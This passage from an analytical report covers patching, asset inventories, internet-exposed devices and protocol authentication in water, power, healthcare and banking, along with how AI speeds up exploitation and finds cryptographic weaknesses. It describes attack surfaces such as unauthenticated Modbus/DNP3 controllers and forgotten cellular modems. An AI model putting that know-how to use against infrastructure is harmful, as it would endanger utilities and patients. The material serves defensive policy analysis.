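These studies also lack good figures for unsupported equipment. In the review by Huff and colleagues, 11% of the catalogue's flaws had no manufacturer's advisory, typically because support for the product had ended. That figure covers flaws in all kinds of software, so it does not show what proportion of the controllers in American pumping stations is past the end of support.

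### Healthcare: only the manufacturer can change the device

A hospital's IT staff can patch its email server themselves, but not an infusion pump. If the pump runs on a commercial operating system, the maker of that system first has to publish a patch, and the maker of the pump then has to confirm that the pump still delivers the right dose with the patch installed. After that, hospital staff have to find every pump of that model, many of them attached to patients, and update each one.

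Since 29 March 2023, Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers that want to sell new medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale. They must also supply a list of each device's software components, which helps hospitals tell whether a newly disclosed flaw affects them. The law covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be open to attack, according to 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance to Address New Federal Requirements*.

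The law, as quoted by the consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, says manufacturers must fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities "on a reasonably justified regular cycle" and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible". It sets no number of days, so manufacturers have more latitude than grid operators. Their duty ends once the patch is available, and this section of the law does not require hospitals to install it.

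The law's larger gap is the equipment that hospitals already own. The FDA explains that the requirements apply to companies that submit a device for review, so a scanner cleared in 2022 may stay in use for well over a decade without meeting them, unless the maker submits a new version. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) that the FDA did not specify in its 2025 guidance how older devices that cannot be patched were to comply. The agency replaced that guidance in February 2026 with *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). The new recommendations are not binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out.

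Regulation can also slow a fix. Morgan Lewis adds that a software change may require a new FDA submission, and that makers must report some patches to the agency as corrections. These checks protect patients, but they keep device makers from patching as quickly as office software companies.

The available measurements describe hospitals' computers better than their devices, and none of the three findings below gives a patch time for pumps, monitors or scanners. In Tenable's comparison, healthcare took an average of 71 days to fix a flaw in a program that manages office computers' security, the second-fastest result of any industry, although telecommunications companies needed only 12 days. By contrast, Cobalt (2025), a company that carries out authorised practice attacks for its customers, found in ten years of test results from 13 industries that healthcare organisations were among the slowest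 to fix serious flaws. They had relatively few, but left many of them open for weeks or months. An older analysis, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, found that healthcare institutions took five times as long as the leading industries.

### Finance: quick at the edge

Banks patch internet-facing systems faster than most organisations do. Moody's found that banking had relatively few old exploited flaws and fixed new ones relatively quickly, which it attributed to closer supervision and more sophisticated defences. In Tenable's data, banks and insurers took an average of 45 days to fix one critical firewall flaw that attackers had used before a patch existed, while most industries took more than 100.

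Finance does well only relative to the other sectors. In an average month of 2025, roughly a third of financial institutions in North America, Britain and western Europe still had an exploited flaw that had been visible for at least 45 days. An average repair time of 45 days also leaves an institution exposed to an attacker who needs five days to exploit a flaw.

SecurityScorecard's earlier study, *Fast and Frivolous*, contradicts the favourable picture. It covered 1.6 million organisations and found that finance took a median of 426 days to fix half of its internet-facing flaws, one of the slowest results, while utilities took 270. The most likely explanation is that it counted all flaws, most of which attackers never use. A bank that fixes the dangerous ones quickly and leaves the rest would do badly on this measure and well on Moody's. The newer studies count only exploited flaws, so they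 are a better guide to risk.

Neither kind of scan can see a bank's core systems, the programs that keep its accounts and process its payments. Many have run for decades on large central computers, and other programs depend on them in ways that staff may not have fully documented. Testing a change takes a long time, and the bank has to find a few hours when payments can stop. In older figures from the Cyentia Institute, organisations in all industries took 15 times as long to patch half of the flaws in Oracle, HP and IBM products as in Microsoft's. Large companies often use such products in their back offices, which suggests that banks may patch their core systems more slowly too, but the figure is not specific to banks.

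Smaller banks often rent their core software, so the supplier decides when to patch it. One patch may protect hundreds of banks in a night, including banks with three IT staff that could never afford a security team like the supplier's. But if the supplier delays, all of those banks stay exposed and can do little about it. Suppliers in general do not have a strong record. Verizon found that only 23% of outside suppliers had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts, and that it took almost eight months for half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions to be fixed. Those figures cover suppliers to every industry, and regulated banking suppliers may do better.

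### What faster exploits change: an illustrative calculation

If a group of operators patches half of its remaining unpatched systems every T days, the share still unpatched t days after disclosure is 2^(−t/T). If attackers first have a working exploit on day E, the average system stays unpatched for (T / ln 2) × 2^(−E/T) days after that, counting systems patched before day E as zero.

The table compares a fast group, which halves its backlog every 7 days, with a slow group, which takes 180 days to do the same. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't describe any particular sector.

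| | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Fast group: share open when the exploit arrives | 5% | 91% |
| Fast group: average days open afterwards | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| Slow group: share open when the exploit arrives | 89% | 99.6% |
| Slow group: average days open afterwards | 231 | 259 |

When the exploit arrives earlier, the fast group loses almost all of its advantage on the first day. These operators used to have 95% of their systems patched before an attack was possible, and now have 9%. The slow group loses more days, about 27 compared with 9, but it was already so exposed that the change hardly matters.

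More attackers, or attackers who can handle more targets, would have the opposite effect. Suppose exploits still take 30 days to arrive, but attackers try twice as often on each day a system is open. For the slow group, this does as much harm as another 231 open days, more than eight times the harm from the faster exploit. For the fast group, it is equivalent to about half a day. A bank is therefore most at risk from AI's effect on speed, and a small waterworks from its effects on skill and scale. Poireault reports that Moody's analysts expect something similar, since cheaper attacks could make smaller companies worth attacking.

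Real backlogs do not shrink as smoothly as the formula implies. Abbasi's figure of 35% still open after 28 days means the backlog halves about every 18 days. At that rate, less than 1% would remain after four or five months. But about 9% of cases, some 47 million, had no near-term prospect of a fix. Most organisations therefore have some systems that are fixed quickly and others that are fixed slowly on the same network, and a bank's forgotten server can be as exposed as a pump controller.

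The formula also assumes that flaws are disclosed before attackers exploit them. In Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, attackers had exploited half of 52 prominent flaws before disclosure, and no patching schedule would have stopped those first attacks. Qualys chose flaws that attackers had turned into weapons, so the share among all flaws is far lower.

### When the update is the problem

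Operators can respond to faster exploits by patching faster, but every update changes software that other programs depend on. They test updates to see whether anything breaks before installing them on critical machines. An operator that cuts testing from three weeks to one day fixes the flaw sooner but is more likely to cause its own outage.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations, some banks lost services and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The outage was expected to cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, according to a Guardian article cited in *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a study of what motivates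 and hinders patching.

The update gave CrowdStrike's monitoring software new information about attackers' methods and was not a security patch. The company sent it out quickly because such information goes out of date. Defenders who want to keep up with AI-accelerated exploitation will send more updates of this kind, which makes the case more relevant. CrowdStrike's mistake was to send the file to customers everywhere at nearly the same time instead of trying it on a small group first. If it had waited even a few hours between groups, most of the affected computers would probably have kept working.

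How quickly a flaw should be patched depends on how easily attackers can reach the machine and how much harm a failed update could do. Attackers can reach a bank's web server from anywhere, and the bank can restore it in an hour if it crashes, so patching it within a day or two is usually worth the risk. Few attackers can reach a pump controller on an isolated network, and a failed update could stop the water supply, so there is less reason to hurry. A three-day deadline for every device would make some utilities less reliable without making them much safer.

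## Do operators know what equipment they have and what is reachable from the internet?

An operator can patch or isolate only the equipment it knows about. A waterworks with a good asset inventory can tell within minutes whether a newly disclosed flaw affects its equipment, while one without an inventory may have to send a technician to check every pumping station.

### What an inventory records and how operators make one

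CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), which eight other agencies in the United States and abroad co-signed, lists 14 details to record first about each device, including its manufacturer, model, location, network address, user accounts and importance to the process. CISA puts the software version in a second tier, although an operator who knows only the model cannot tell whether a device already has a patch. It puts the way a device communicates, such as by cable, satellite or mobile network, in the lowest tier. That ranking is now outdated, because in July 2026 attackers reached many water controllers through cellular modems, small boxes that connect equipment to the mobile phone network.

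Operators usually begin with documents such as purchase records, contractors' agreements, manuals and maintenance logs. These show what was bought or installed, which may differ from what is there now. Staff then walk the sites, open the cabinets and read the labels. This is slow for a utility with dozens of unstaffed tanks and pumping stations, but staff can find devices that appear in no document and rarely send any data. CISA also recommends surveying the network and recording every later change, including those made during emergency repairs, because the record becomes inaccurate when a technician replaces a controller without noting it.

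Operators can find the devices on a network in two ways. Passive monitoring copies the network's traffic and identifies devices from it, while active scanning sends each device a request and reads the reply. *A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools* (2022) explains the trade-off. Passive monitoring adds no traffic but misses any device that is silent at the time. Active scanning finds more devices, but it can stop a controller by sending a request to a part of the device that cannot handle it, or by sending more requests than the device can process.

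Many older grid devices have small processors designed to repeat one control task, and frequent requests can overwhelm them, according to *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026). Some medical devices have the same weakness, and a hospital cannot risk freezing an infusion pump while it is delivering a drug.

Experts disagree about how far this caution should go. Langner (2018), a control-system security consultant, accepts that general-purpose scanners can disrupt old equipment, and says his company was among the first to warn about it. But he rejects the blanket claim that scanning is unsafe as a legend. He says companies that sell passive monitoring are inconsistent, because they warn customers that scans can disrupt a plant, yet when their own sensors detect a stranger's scan, they label it reconnaissance rather than attempted disruption.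 *ICS Asset Inventory*, a study of one common controller, also reports that vendors and practitioners make conflicting claims about which method gives the fuller record.

The risk of scanning probably depends largely on the request. A single query of the kind a controller's own engineering software sends every day is far less risky than a sweep that tries every kind of request. Operators can also reduce the risk by scanning during a planned shutdown or testing the method on a spare device first.

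### What each sector has to record

NERC's standards require grid operators to classify their systems as high, medium or low impact and to review the result at least every 15 months. For high- and medium-impact systems, operators must also record the installed software and the network connections each system accepts. They must run an active test of high-impact systems every three years, but may test a copy to avoid disturbing the real system.

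The duty is much weaker for low-impact systems. An operator must list the sites that contain them, but the standard explicitly does not require a list of the systems themselves. A company can therefore comply while knowing only that a substation contains some low-impact equipment. The extra controls that FERC approved for these systems in March 2026 do not require a device list either.

There is little public evidence on how complete grid operators' equipment inventories are. The best hint is that NIST, the US standards agency, developed an example of an automated inventory for control equipment because energy companies had asked for one. That suggests some companies found it hard to keep records up to date by hand, but the project gives no error rate for those records.

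Water systems have a weaker duty. A 2018 law requires larger community systems to certify a risk assessment that considers their computers, but it doesn't require them to list their devices. The last deadline in the latest round, for systems serving fewer than 50,000 people, was 30 June 2026. A utility could have certified its assessment that month and lost control of a pump in July through a modem the assessment didn't mention. The law exempts roughly 40,000 community systems because they are too small.

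Of the 606 water utilities that answered a 2021 survey by the Water Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, about 38% said they had identified all the IT devices on their networks, and about 31% said they had done so for OT. Utilities that answer a cybersecurity survey probably pay more attention to security than those that don't, so the shares across the sector may have been lower. Some utilities will have improved in the five years since.

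EPA's inspector general checked larger water systems from the outside. Besides the 97 systems with serious vulnerabilities, *Management Implication Report* (Evans, 2024) lists another 211, serving more than 82 million people, with lesser problems involving entry points visible from the internet. An outside check can't show whether a utility's own records are accurate, but it does show that some larger systems also have equipment visible from the internet.

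Hospitals have far more devices to track. *Analyzing medical device connectivity and its effect on cyber security* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2020) surveyed German hospitals, especially university medical centres. The hospitals had an average of 25,150 medical devices, and the median number connected to a network was 3,600. An ordinary community hospital will have fewer. Radiology and intensive care were among the heaviest users of networked devices, so much of the equipment that is hardest to track is also among the most essential to doctors.

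Hospital devices also move between wards and arrive by many routes. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, written for the specialists who run heart-lung machines, warns that purchases can be missed if they cost too little to count as capital equipment. The EU's cybersecurity agency has concluded that hospitals need automated tools to find their devices, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*.

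The US federal security rule for patient records has long required hospitals to analyse risks, but it has not explicitly required them to list their equipment. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed requiring a written inventory and a network map, both updated at least once a year. Because the rule protects patient data, the inventory could still omit devices that neither hold such data nor affect the systems that do.

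Banks depend heavily on outside software, so they also need a record of suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint told SecureWorld that laws like DORA shift attention from individual organisations to their whole supply chains. If a payments supplier is hacked, a bank with a good register can quickly see which of its services are affected. DORA also requires firms to inventory their own systems, because a list of contracts does not show which software version a server runs.

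When EU supervisors held a trial with about 1,000 firms in 2024, only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. Many of the errors were formatting mistakes or missing codes, so the result is a better measure of how ready firms were to report than of how well they knew their suppliers. Supervisors officially collected the registers in 2025 and used them to choose 19 critical suppliers for direct oversight that November. American regulators expect banks to know their suppliers, but no US law requires a standard register that would let supervisors see which suppliers many banks share.

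### Connections the owner does not know about

An operator that carefully records its own purchases can still miss equipment that others installed. Water utilities often hire an integrator, a company that designs and sets up control systems, and the integrator may add a modem so that its engineers can fix faults remotely. The modem may still be connected years after the contract has ended and the engineers have left.

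On 30 July 2026 CISA (2026) warned water utilities that attackers were targeting systems of all sizes, partly through cellular modems that operators, vendors or integrators had installed. Some of those modems might be missing from a utility's documents and routine scans, so CISA told even organisations with mature security to check their outside connections.

A routine scan can miss such a modem because it covers only the internet addresses that the utility knows are its own, and the modem gets its address from the mobile carrier. Passive monitoring at headquarters can also miss it, because traffic from a modem beside a controller at a remote tank may never cross the monitored network. Checking the utility's phone bill sometimes works better, but not if the contractor pays for the connection.

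The same contractor may also have made the same mistake in many towns. The FBI noted that several victims had similar network set-ups supplied by third parties, according to *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre. WaterISAC therefore advised utilities to contact the contractors that set up their systems. It also advised them to keep their own copy of each controller's program, because a utility cannot restore a controller by itself if its contractor holds the only copy.

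The evidence on how common these hidden connections are is indirect. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports that hundreds of water controllers are open to the internet and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising. Forescout, a security company, looked at the cities affected in July and found remote-access services that carried the names of water utilities and had been abandoned for months or years. One server had shown only a default web page since April 2019. Such forgotten equipment suggests that nobody was keeping a full list of equipment.

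CISA published new guidance on reducing internet exposure on 21 August (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). It asks operators to find out which of their systems are reachable from the internet, decide which need to be, take the rest off the internet, secure what remains and repeat the exercise regularly (gHale, 2026, *Feds' Guidance on Reducing Internet Exposure*). Necessary remote access can stay, but it should pass through a central gateway that checks who is connecting, instead of going straight to a controller.

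By June 2025, CISA had already recommended nearly the same steps in its *Internet Exposure Reduction Guidance*. The August text adds a warning about controllers wired directly to cellular modems, and advises operators to look for equipment that might sit under a vendor's, a contractor's or an old system's infrastructure. Those are the right places to look, but a utility has to remember who its past contractors were. The guidance is also voluntary, so the towns with the worst records are the least likely to make much progress with it.

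### How many devices are exposed?

Several companies and researchers scan the internet and count the industrial devices that respond. On 3 August 2026, Forescout counted 4,407 controllers from one large manufacturer, 2,844 of them in the United States. More than 70% of the American ones were on mobile carriers' networks. The total fell by 47% between March 2020 and June 2026, from 7,814 to 4,169, so warnings and replacements seem to have had some effect. It was about 6% higher in August, which may be ordinary variation between scans.

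This count covers exposed controllers in every industry. CyberScoop's headline, *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems*, refers to controllers of a kind that water systems use, wherever they are installed. Forescout found only 22 in the cities that attackers had targeted, and could not confirm that they belonged to the utilities.

Broader counts of industrial control devices, which can include a hospital's thermostat as well as a town's water pump, give much larger numbers. A 2024 report by Censys, a company that scans the internet, found over 145,000 exposed devices worldwide, more than a third of them in the United States, according to Snow (2024). Another analysis, summarised by WaterISAC, counted over 40,000 in the United States, but only about 18,000 after excluding building controls such as heating systems.

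Narrower counts are a better measure of danger. Censys found nearly 400 operator screens at US water facilities that anyone could reach online, according to WaterISAC's *Censys Identified Nearly 400 Internet-Exposed HMIs Connected to U.S. Water Facilities* (2025). Some required a password and others only displayed readings, but 40 let any visitor take control. That is about 10%, whereas the 40,000-device analysis put the share of water screens open to manipulation at nearly half. The two studies may have examined different screens or defined control differently, and owners may have added passwords in the meantime.

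Estimates for healthcare differ even more. In 2024 Censys counted 14,004 internet addresses that exposed medical devices or systems handling patient data. A year later Modat, another security company, counted more than 1.2 million exposed healthcare devices and systems. The higher count is not evidence of growth, because Modat used far broader categories. None of these studies gives a separate figure for electricity. A total for banks would mean little, since banks put their websites and payment services online on purpose.

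A careless count also includes decoys, which researchers put online to imitate real controllers and record what attackers do. CISA noted in its 2025 guidance that one scanning service's data included them. A device whose carrier gives it a new IP address may appear twice, while one that is switched off or uses an unusual protocol may not appear at all. Scans also rarely identify the owner, especially on a mobile network, where the registered name is the carrier's. In one city, Forescout found 15 devices with neighbouring IP addresses, similar serial numbers and identical map coordinates. They plausibly belonged to a single utility, but the data didn't prove it.

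A falling count is therefore better evidence than any single total if the same company measures the same thing each time, though exposure may still be rising among systems the count leaves out. Forescout's figures cover one manufacturer, so they are compatible with CISA's statement in August that the number and range of systems reachable from the internet were growing.

### Why an unknown device defeats both patching and isolation

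An unrecorded device gets no patch, because nobody connects the manufacturer's notice to it. Suppose a utility has 100 devices and each has an independent 95% chance of being on the utility's equipment list. On average five are missing, and the chance that the list is complete is about 0.6%. Even if the utility patched every listed device within a day, an attacker could still exploit any unlisted device that has a flaw.

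Isolation is the usual answer when an operator cannot patch, but it also depends on knowing what equipment is there and how it can be reached. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes mapping which parts of the network need to communicate, then setting firewalls to allow only that traffic. A firewall between the office and the pumps does not block traffic through a modem attached to a pump controller. If the modem is missing from the inventory, the operator may believe the controller is isolated and so decide that an old flaw can wait.

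When nobody can explain some of the traffic on a network, NIST suggests temporarily allowing and recording all communication between two parts of it, then reviewing the record, which may reveal undocumented connections. The record will miss a modem whose traffic bypasses the recording point, so someone still has to visit the site. In July 2026 CISA and its partners issued advice on isolating vital systems from other networks during a crisis. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* tells utilities to begin by documenting every connection, including vendors' connections. A utility that skips this step could disconnect its office network in an emergency and leave an attacker's route open.

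Faster exploits add little to the danger here, because attackers may not need an exploit to use a controller that accepts commands from anyone on the internet. Sai Molige, who leads threat hunting at Forescout, told CyberScoop that the July attacks looked more like mass scanning than the use of unknown flaws. The larger risk is that AI could sort through scan results at scale. Scanning already finds thousands of devices, but a person has to work out what each one does and whether it is worth attacking. If AI agents take over that work, a small town's forgotten controller will no longer be protected by being one of thousands.

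## Which control, medical and payment protocols check who is giving an order?

A forgotten pump controller is dangerous mainly because it may carry out a stranger's commands. Whether it does depends on the protocol it uses to exchange messages. Engineers designed most industrial and hospital protocols for private networks where every machine had the same owner, so the basic versions do not check who sent a message. Payment protocols check far more because they connect banks, shops and customers who have good reason not to trust one another.

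### A pump command and a payment

Suppose a control room sends a programmable logic controller (PLC) the command to start a pump. Authentication lets the PLC confirm that the command came from the control room. Integrity protection lets it detect whether anyone altered the command on the way, for example by changing "start" to "stop". Encryption hides the command from anyone listening to the network, but it matters least here because anyone outside the pumping station can hear that the pump is on. A $500 payment needs all three, because the receiving bank must know which bank sent the instruction and that nobody has raised the amount, and the customer expects privacy.

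Protocols usually provide authentication and integrity together. With a message authentication code, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the key and the message to compute a short code, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. With a digital signature, the sender signs with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signatures avoid sharing a secret but take much more computing. Either method must also cover a counter or the time, so that the receiver can reject a genuine command that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

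A programmable logic controller (PLC) whose protocol has no authentication carries out any correctly formatted command. An intruder who can reach it needs no exploit, and a patch would not help because the PLC is working as designed.

### Power and water: security as an optional extra

Modbus, a protocol from 1979, is common in water plants and factories. It lets other machines read and change a controller's stored values, but in its basic form it cannot identify those machines. Modbus Security, a 2018 version, sends the same messages over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that protects websites. Both machines identify themselves with certificates, digital documents that tie a public key to a named device.

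North American power and water utilities use DNP3 to communicate with distant substations and pumping stations. Its designers put availability ahead of confidentiality and integrity, according to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021). DNP3 Secure Authentication adds message authentication codes, mainly so that equipment can confirm who sent a command. A utility that also wants to keep its messages secret can add TLS.

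Utilities in Europe and many other regions use IEC 60870-5 for the same job. Its basic form also lacks authentication. IEC 62351, a family of security standards for power-system communications, adds optional authentication and TLS.

*Missed Opportunities* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2022) has the best count of how many operators use these options. It is based on a 2021 scan of the whole of the older and larger part of the public internet, which looked for devices that accepted ordinary messages and devices that accepted the TLS version.

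| Protocol | Year of the TLS version | Devices accepting ordinary messages | Devices accepting TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 2018 | 30,083 | 0 |
| DNP3 | 2014 | 503 | 5 |
| IEC 60870-5 (network version) | 2014 | 4,484 | 1 |

These figures are five years old and probably understate the use of secure versions, because an operator careful enough to turn on TLS is unlikely to leave a controller open to the internet. The scan also could not detect DNP3 Secure Authentication, which works without TLS. Even so, the bias would have to be very large for secure versions to be common when the scan found zero out of 30,083.

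Only about 7.2% of devices using newer industrial protocols, which included security from the start, offered TLS, compared with 0.4% of those using older protocols. Of all the devices that offered TLS, 42% had security weaknesses, such as outdated settings or no control over who could connect. A secure version of a protocol therefore protects an operator only if it is configured properly.

IEC 61850 is the modern standard for communication inside substations. Its fast messages, which carry measurements and orders to open circuit breakers, have no built-in security, according to *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security* (2025). Some of these messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds, because a fault can damage equipment if the breaker opens late.

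The first attempt to secure Sampled Value messages, which carry electrical measurements, was too slow. According to *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026), the 2007 edition of the relevant IEC 62351 standard recommended digital signatures, which took several milliseconds each to check. Measurements can arrive 4,000 times a second, but a device that needed 4 milliseconds per signature could check only 250 a second. The 2020 edition instead specifies message authentication codes, which are fast enough.

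With the faster method, all the devices in a group share one key, so an intruder who takes over any of them can forge messages from the others, as *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) points out. A signature would prevent this, since only the sender holds the private key. Because a shared key allows such forgery, IEC 62351 also recommends checking whether a message makes sense, for example whether it arrives in the right order.

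Internet scans cannot show how many IEC 61850 installations are secure, because IEC 61850 messages normally stay inside the substation. This also limits the danger, since an attacker must first get into the substation's network. Operators rely on similar barriers around older protocols, but that protection failed in a Polish case involving a private mobile network.

### Healthcare: old messages and a newer web standard

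Hospitals use HL7 version 2, which dates from the late 1980s, to pass admissions, drug orders and test results between computer systems. The standard does not require the receiving system to authenticate the sender, and it leaves encryption to the hospital. A hospital can encrypt the connection between two systems only if both systems' suppliers support it, and a large hospital may have hundreds of these connections.

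DICOM, the standard for medical images, carries scans from the scanner to the archive and on to the radiologist's screen. Machines identify themselves by a name, which the standard does not require them to prove. DICOM offers optional TLS connections and image signing, so a hospital can authenticate machines and detect altered images if its scanner, archive and viewing software all support the same options. Many hospitals instead rely on keeping imaging equipment on a separate network.

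When authentication is weak, a waterworks pump controller acts on a forged command at once, while a doctor or nurse often reads a forged HL7 message or scan before anyone treats the patient. Staff may notice an absurd result but are less likely to catch a plausible one.

In Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), HL7's newer, web-based standard, software requests a record over a TLS connection, and the record system checks a token, a temporary digital pass that limits what the software may see. The standard leaves most of these checks to general web security methods, so they depend on how a supplier builds the system. US rules for certified health record systems require the checks on the interfaces that patients' apps use to get data. FHIR is therefore usually better protected than HL7 version 2, but hospitals still use version 2 messages for much of their internal traffic.

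There are few reliable public counts of how many hospitals protect their HL7 and DICOM traffic. Scanning companies have found thousands of medical systems exposed to the internet, which suggests that some hospitals don't even keep this traffic on a private network. But these scans provide little information about hospitals whose systems aren't exposed to the internet.

### Finance: authentication is the normal case

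A chip card holds a secret key that the bank can also compute. For each purchase, the chip uses this key to produce a code from details such as the amount and a counter, and the bank checks the code before approving the payment. The check shows that the card is genuine and that the amount has not been changed. A thief who copies the data from one purchase cannot reuse it for another chip payment.

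The chip standard does not require shops to encrypt the card number, and it lets card issuers choose whether to ask for a PIN. Most in-person card payments worldwide now use chips, but chips do not protect online purchases in which the customer types in the card number. Extra checks for these purchases, such as a prompt in the bank's app, are mandatory in some countries and optional in others.

Banks send many international payment instructions through Swift, a messaging network that more than 11,000 institutions use. Swift authenticates the sending institution, encrypts the message and protects it from alteration. Members cannot choose an insecure version, so adoption is essentially complete. These checks show which institution's system sent an order, but not whether an honest employee wrote it, so in 2016 thieves could send orders from Bangladesh Bank's own systems.

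Banks also offer web interfaces to mobile apps and outside companies. Nearly all of these use TLS, and most also require a token. EU rules require outside payment services to identify themselves to banks with certificates. The bank's software must still check that each customer can see only their own accounts, and programmers often get this wrong. Such a flaw is in the bank's own program rather than the protocol, so faster discovery of software flaws matters more to a bank than to an operator whose controllers accept commands from anyone.

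### Why secure versions spread slowly

In February 2026 CISA published interviews with operators in water, energy, chemicals, transport and food about why they still used insecure protocols (WaterISAC, *CISA Releases "Barriers to Secure OT Communication" Guidance for Owners and Operators*, 2026). Secure versions had existed "for over two decades", according to CISA's guidance as quoted by MeriTalk. That is true of some protocols, but operators of Modbus equipment have had a secure version for much less time, as the table shows.

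Adoption is slow partly because industrial equipment often outlives several revisions of a standard, and an older controller may lack the processing power or memory for the secure version. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally, and some manufacturers also charge a licence fee.

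Partial upgrades are less useful because both machines must support the secure version of a protocol. A utility that replaces 9 of its 10 controllers has to keep the old protocol running for the tenth. Some operators instead put a gateway in front of old equipment to authenticate and protect its traffic across the network. This is cheaper than replacing everything, but it does not protect messages between the gateway and the equipment.

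Key management involves issuing a certificate to every device, renewing it, and revoking it if the device is stolen. Most of the operators CISA interviewed found this difficult and needed outside help. Control engineers looked after the equipment while security staff looked after the certificates, and often neither group was fully responsible. Operators also feared that a device might reject a vital safety message because a certificate had expired. Some planned to ignore expiry dates at first and enforce them later.

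The timing limit is a smaller obstacle now that message authentication codes can meet it, but operators still worry about older devices with slow processors. They also worry that encryption will prevent staff from monitoring their own network. CISA found that much of this concern comes from confusing encryption with signing. An operator can authenticate commands while leaving them readable, which is enough for most pump commands.

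These reasons make the slow adoption of authentication understandable. Operators told CISA that segmentation and network monitoring had more predictable costs. A utility with money for only one project may reasonably isolate its controllers first, because isolation protects every device behind the barrier, including those that will never support authentication. But one unknown connection through the barrier then gives an attacker full control.

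### What AI changes where protocols are open

Attackers need no exploit where a protocol has no authentication, so AI helps them much more by supplying skill than by adding speed. The rules of Modbus and DNP3 are public, and the hard part has been working out which of a controller's many values governs a pump. In the *PLCBench* experiments, AI agents did some of that work themselves, and they did better when every controller had the same interface.

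Power companies are modernising by replacing wiring and manufacturers' own protocols with shared standards such as IEC 61850, which let equipment from different makers work together. Shared standards also let an attacker reuse at one site what worked at another. A company that modernises without turning on authentication loses the protection of having a system attackers don't know, and doesn't replace it.

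Even if a plant authenticates commands, AI-assisted intruders can take over a computer that has permission to send them, or steal that computer's keys. To do either, they have to break into an ordinary workstation or server, which staff can patch and monitor far more easily than an old controller.

### What AI found in cryptography in 2026

Payment systems use public-key cryptography to set up secure connections and verify signatures, according to PYMNTS's *Quantum Risk Puts Banks' Payment Partners Under Scrutiny* (2026). This authentication is secure only as long as nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do this for the methods in common use. Nobody has built one, but NIST has published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography.

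AI has now found cryptographic weaknesses without using quantum computers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it against a weaker version of the scheme, but confirming the AES result takes expert effort.

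Anthropic then published papers on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the replacements governments want everyone to adopt. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company found no practical way to break either but was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long term. The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets security rules for the most sensitive US government systems, still recommends moving to them.

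In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to Anthropic's papers and are not "an immediate threat to the public". The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the unpublished findings and are withholding their methods.

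The statement omits the details a bank would most need. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. The companies also did not define "immediate" or say how much computing an attack would need. They had an interest in reassuring the public, since they were also arguing against limits on legitimate cryptography research.

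In a more worrying account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing. This is compatible with the joint statement if almost no one can afford that much computing for now. But costs can fall, and a hostile state could pay more than a criminal gang could.

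The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the wording of the NSA's advice that the most common elliptic-curve methods, a type of public-key cryptography, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says it received a briefing, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other common method, are affected.

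Despite their reassurance, the companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now, and to finish critical systems sooner. They would have little reason to hurry if they expected decades of safety.

### What it means for the four sectors

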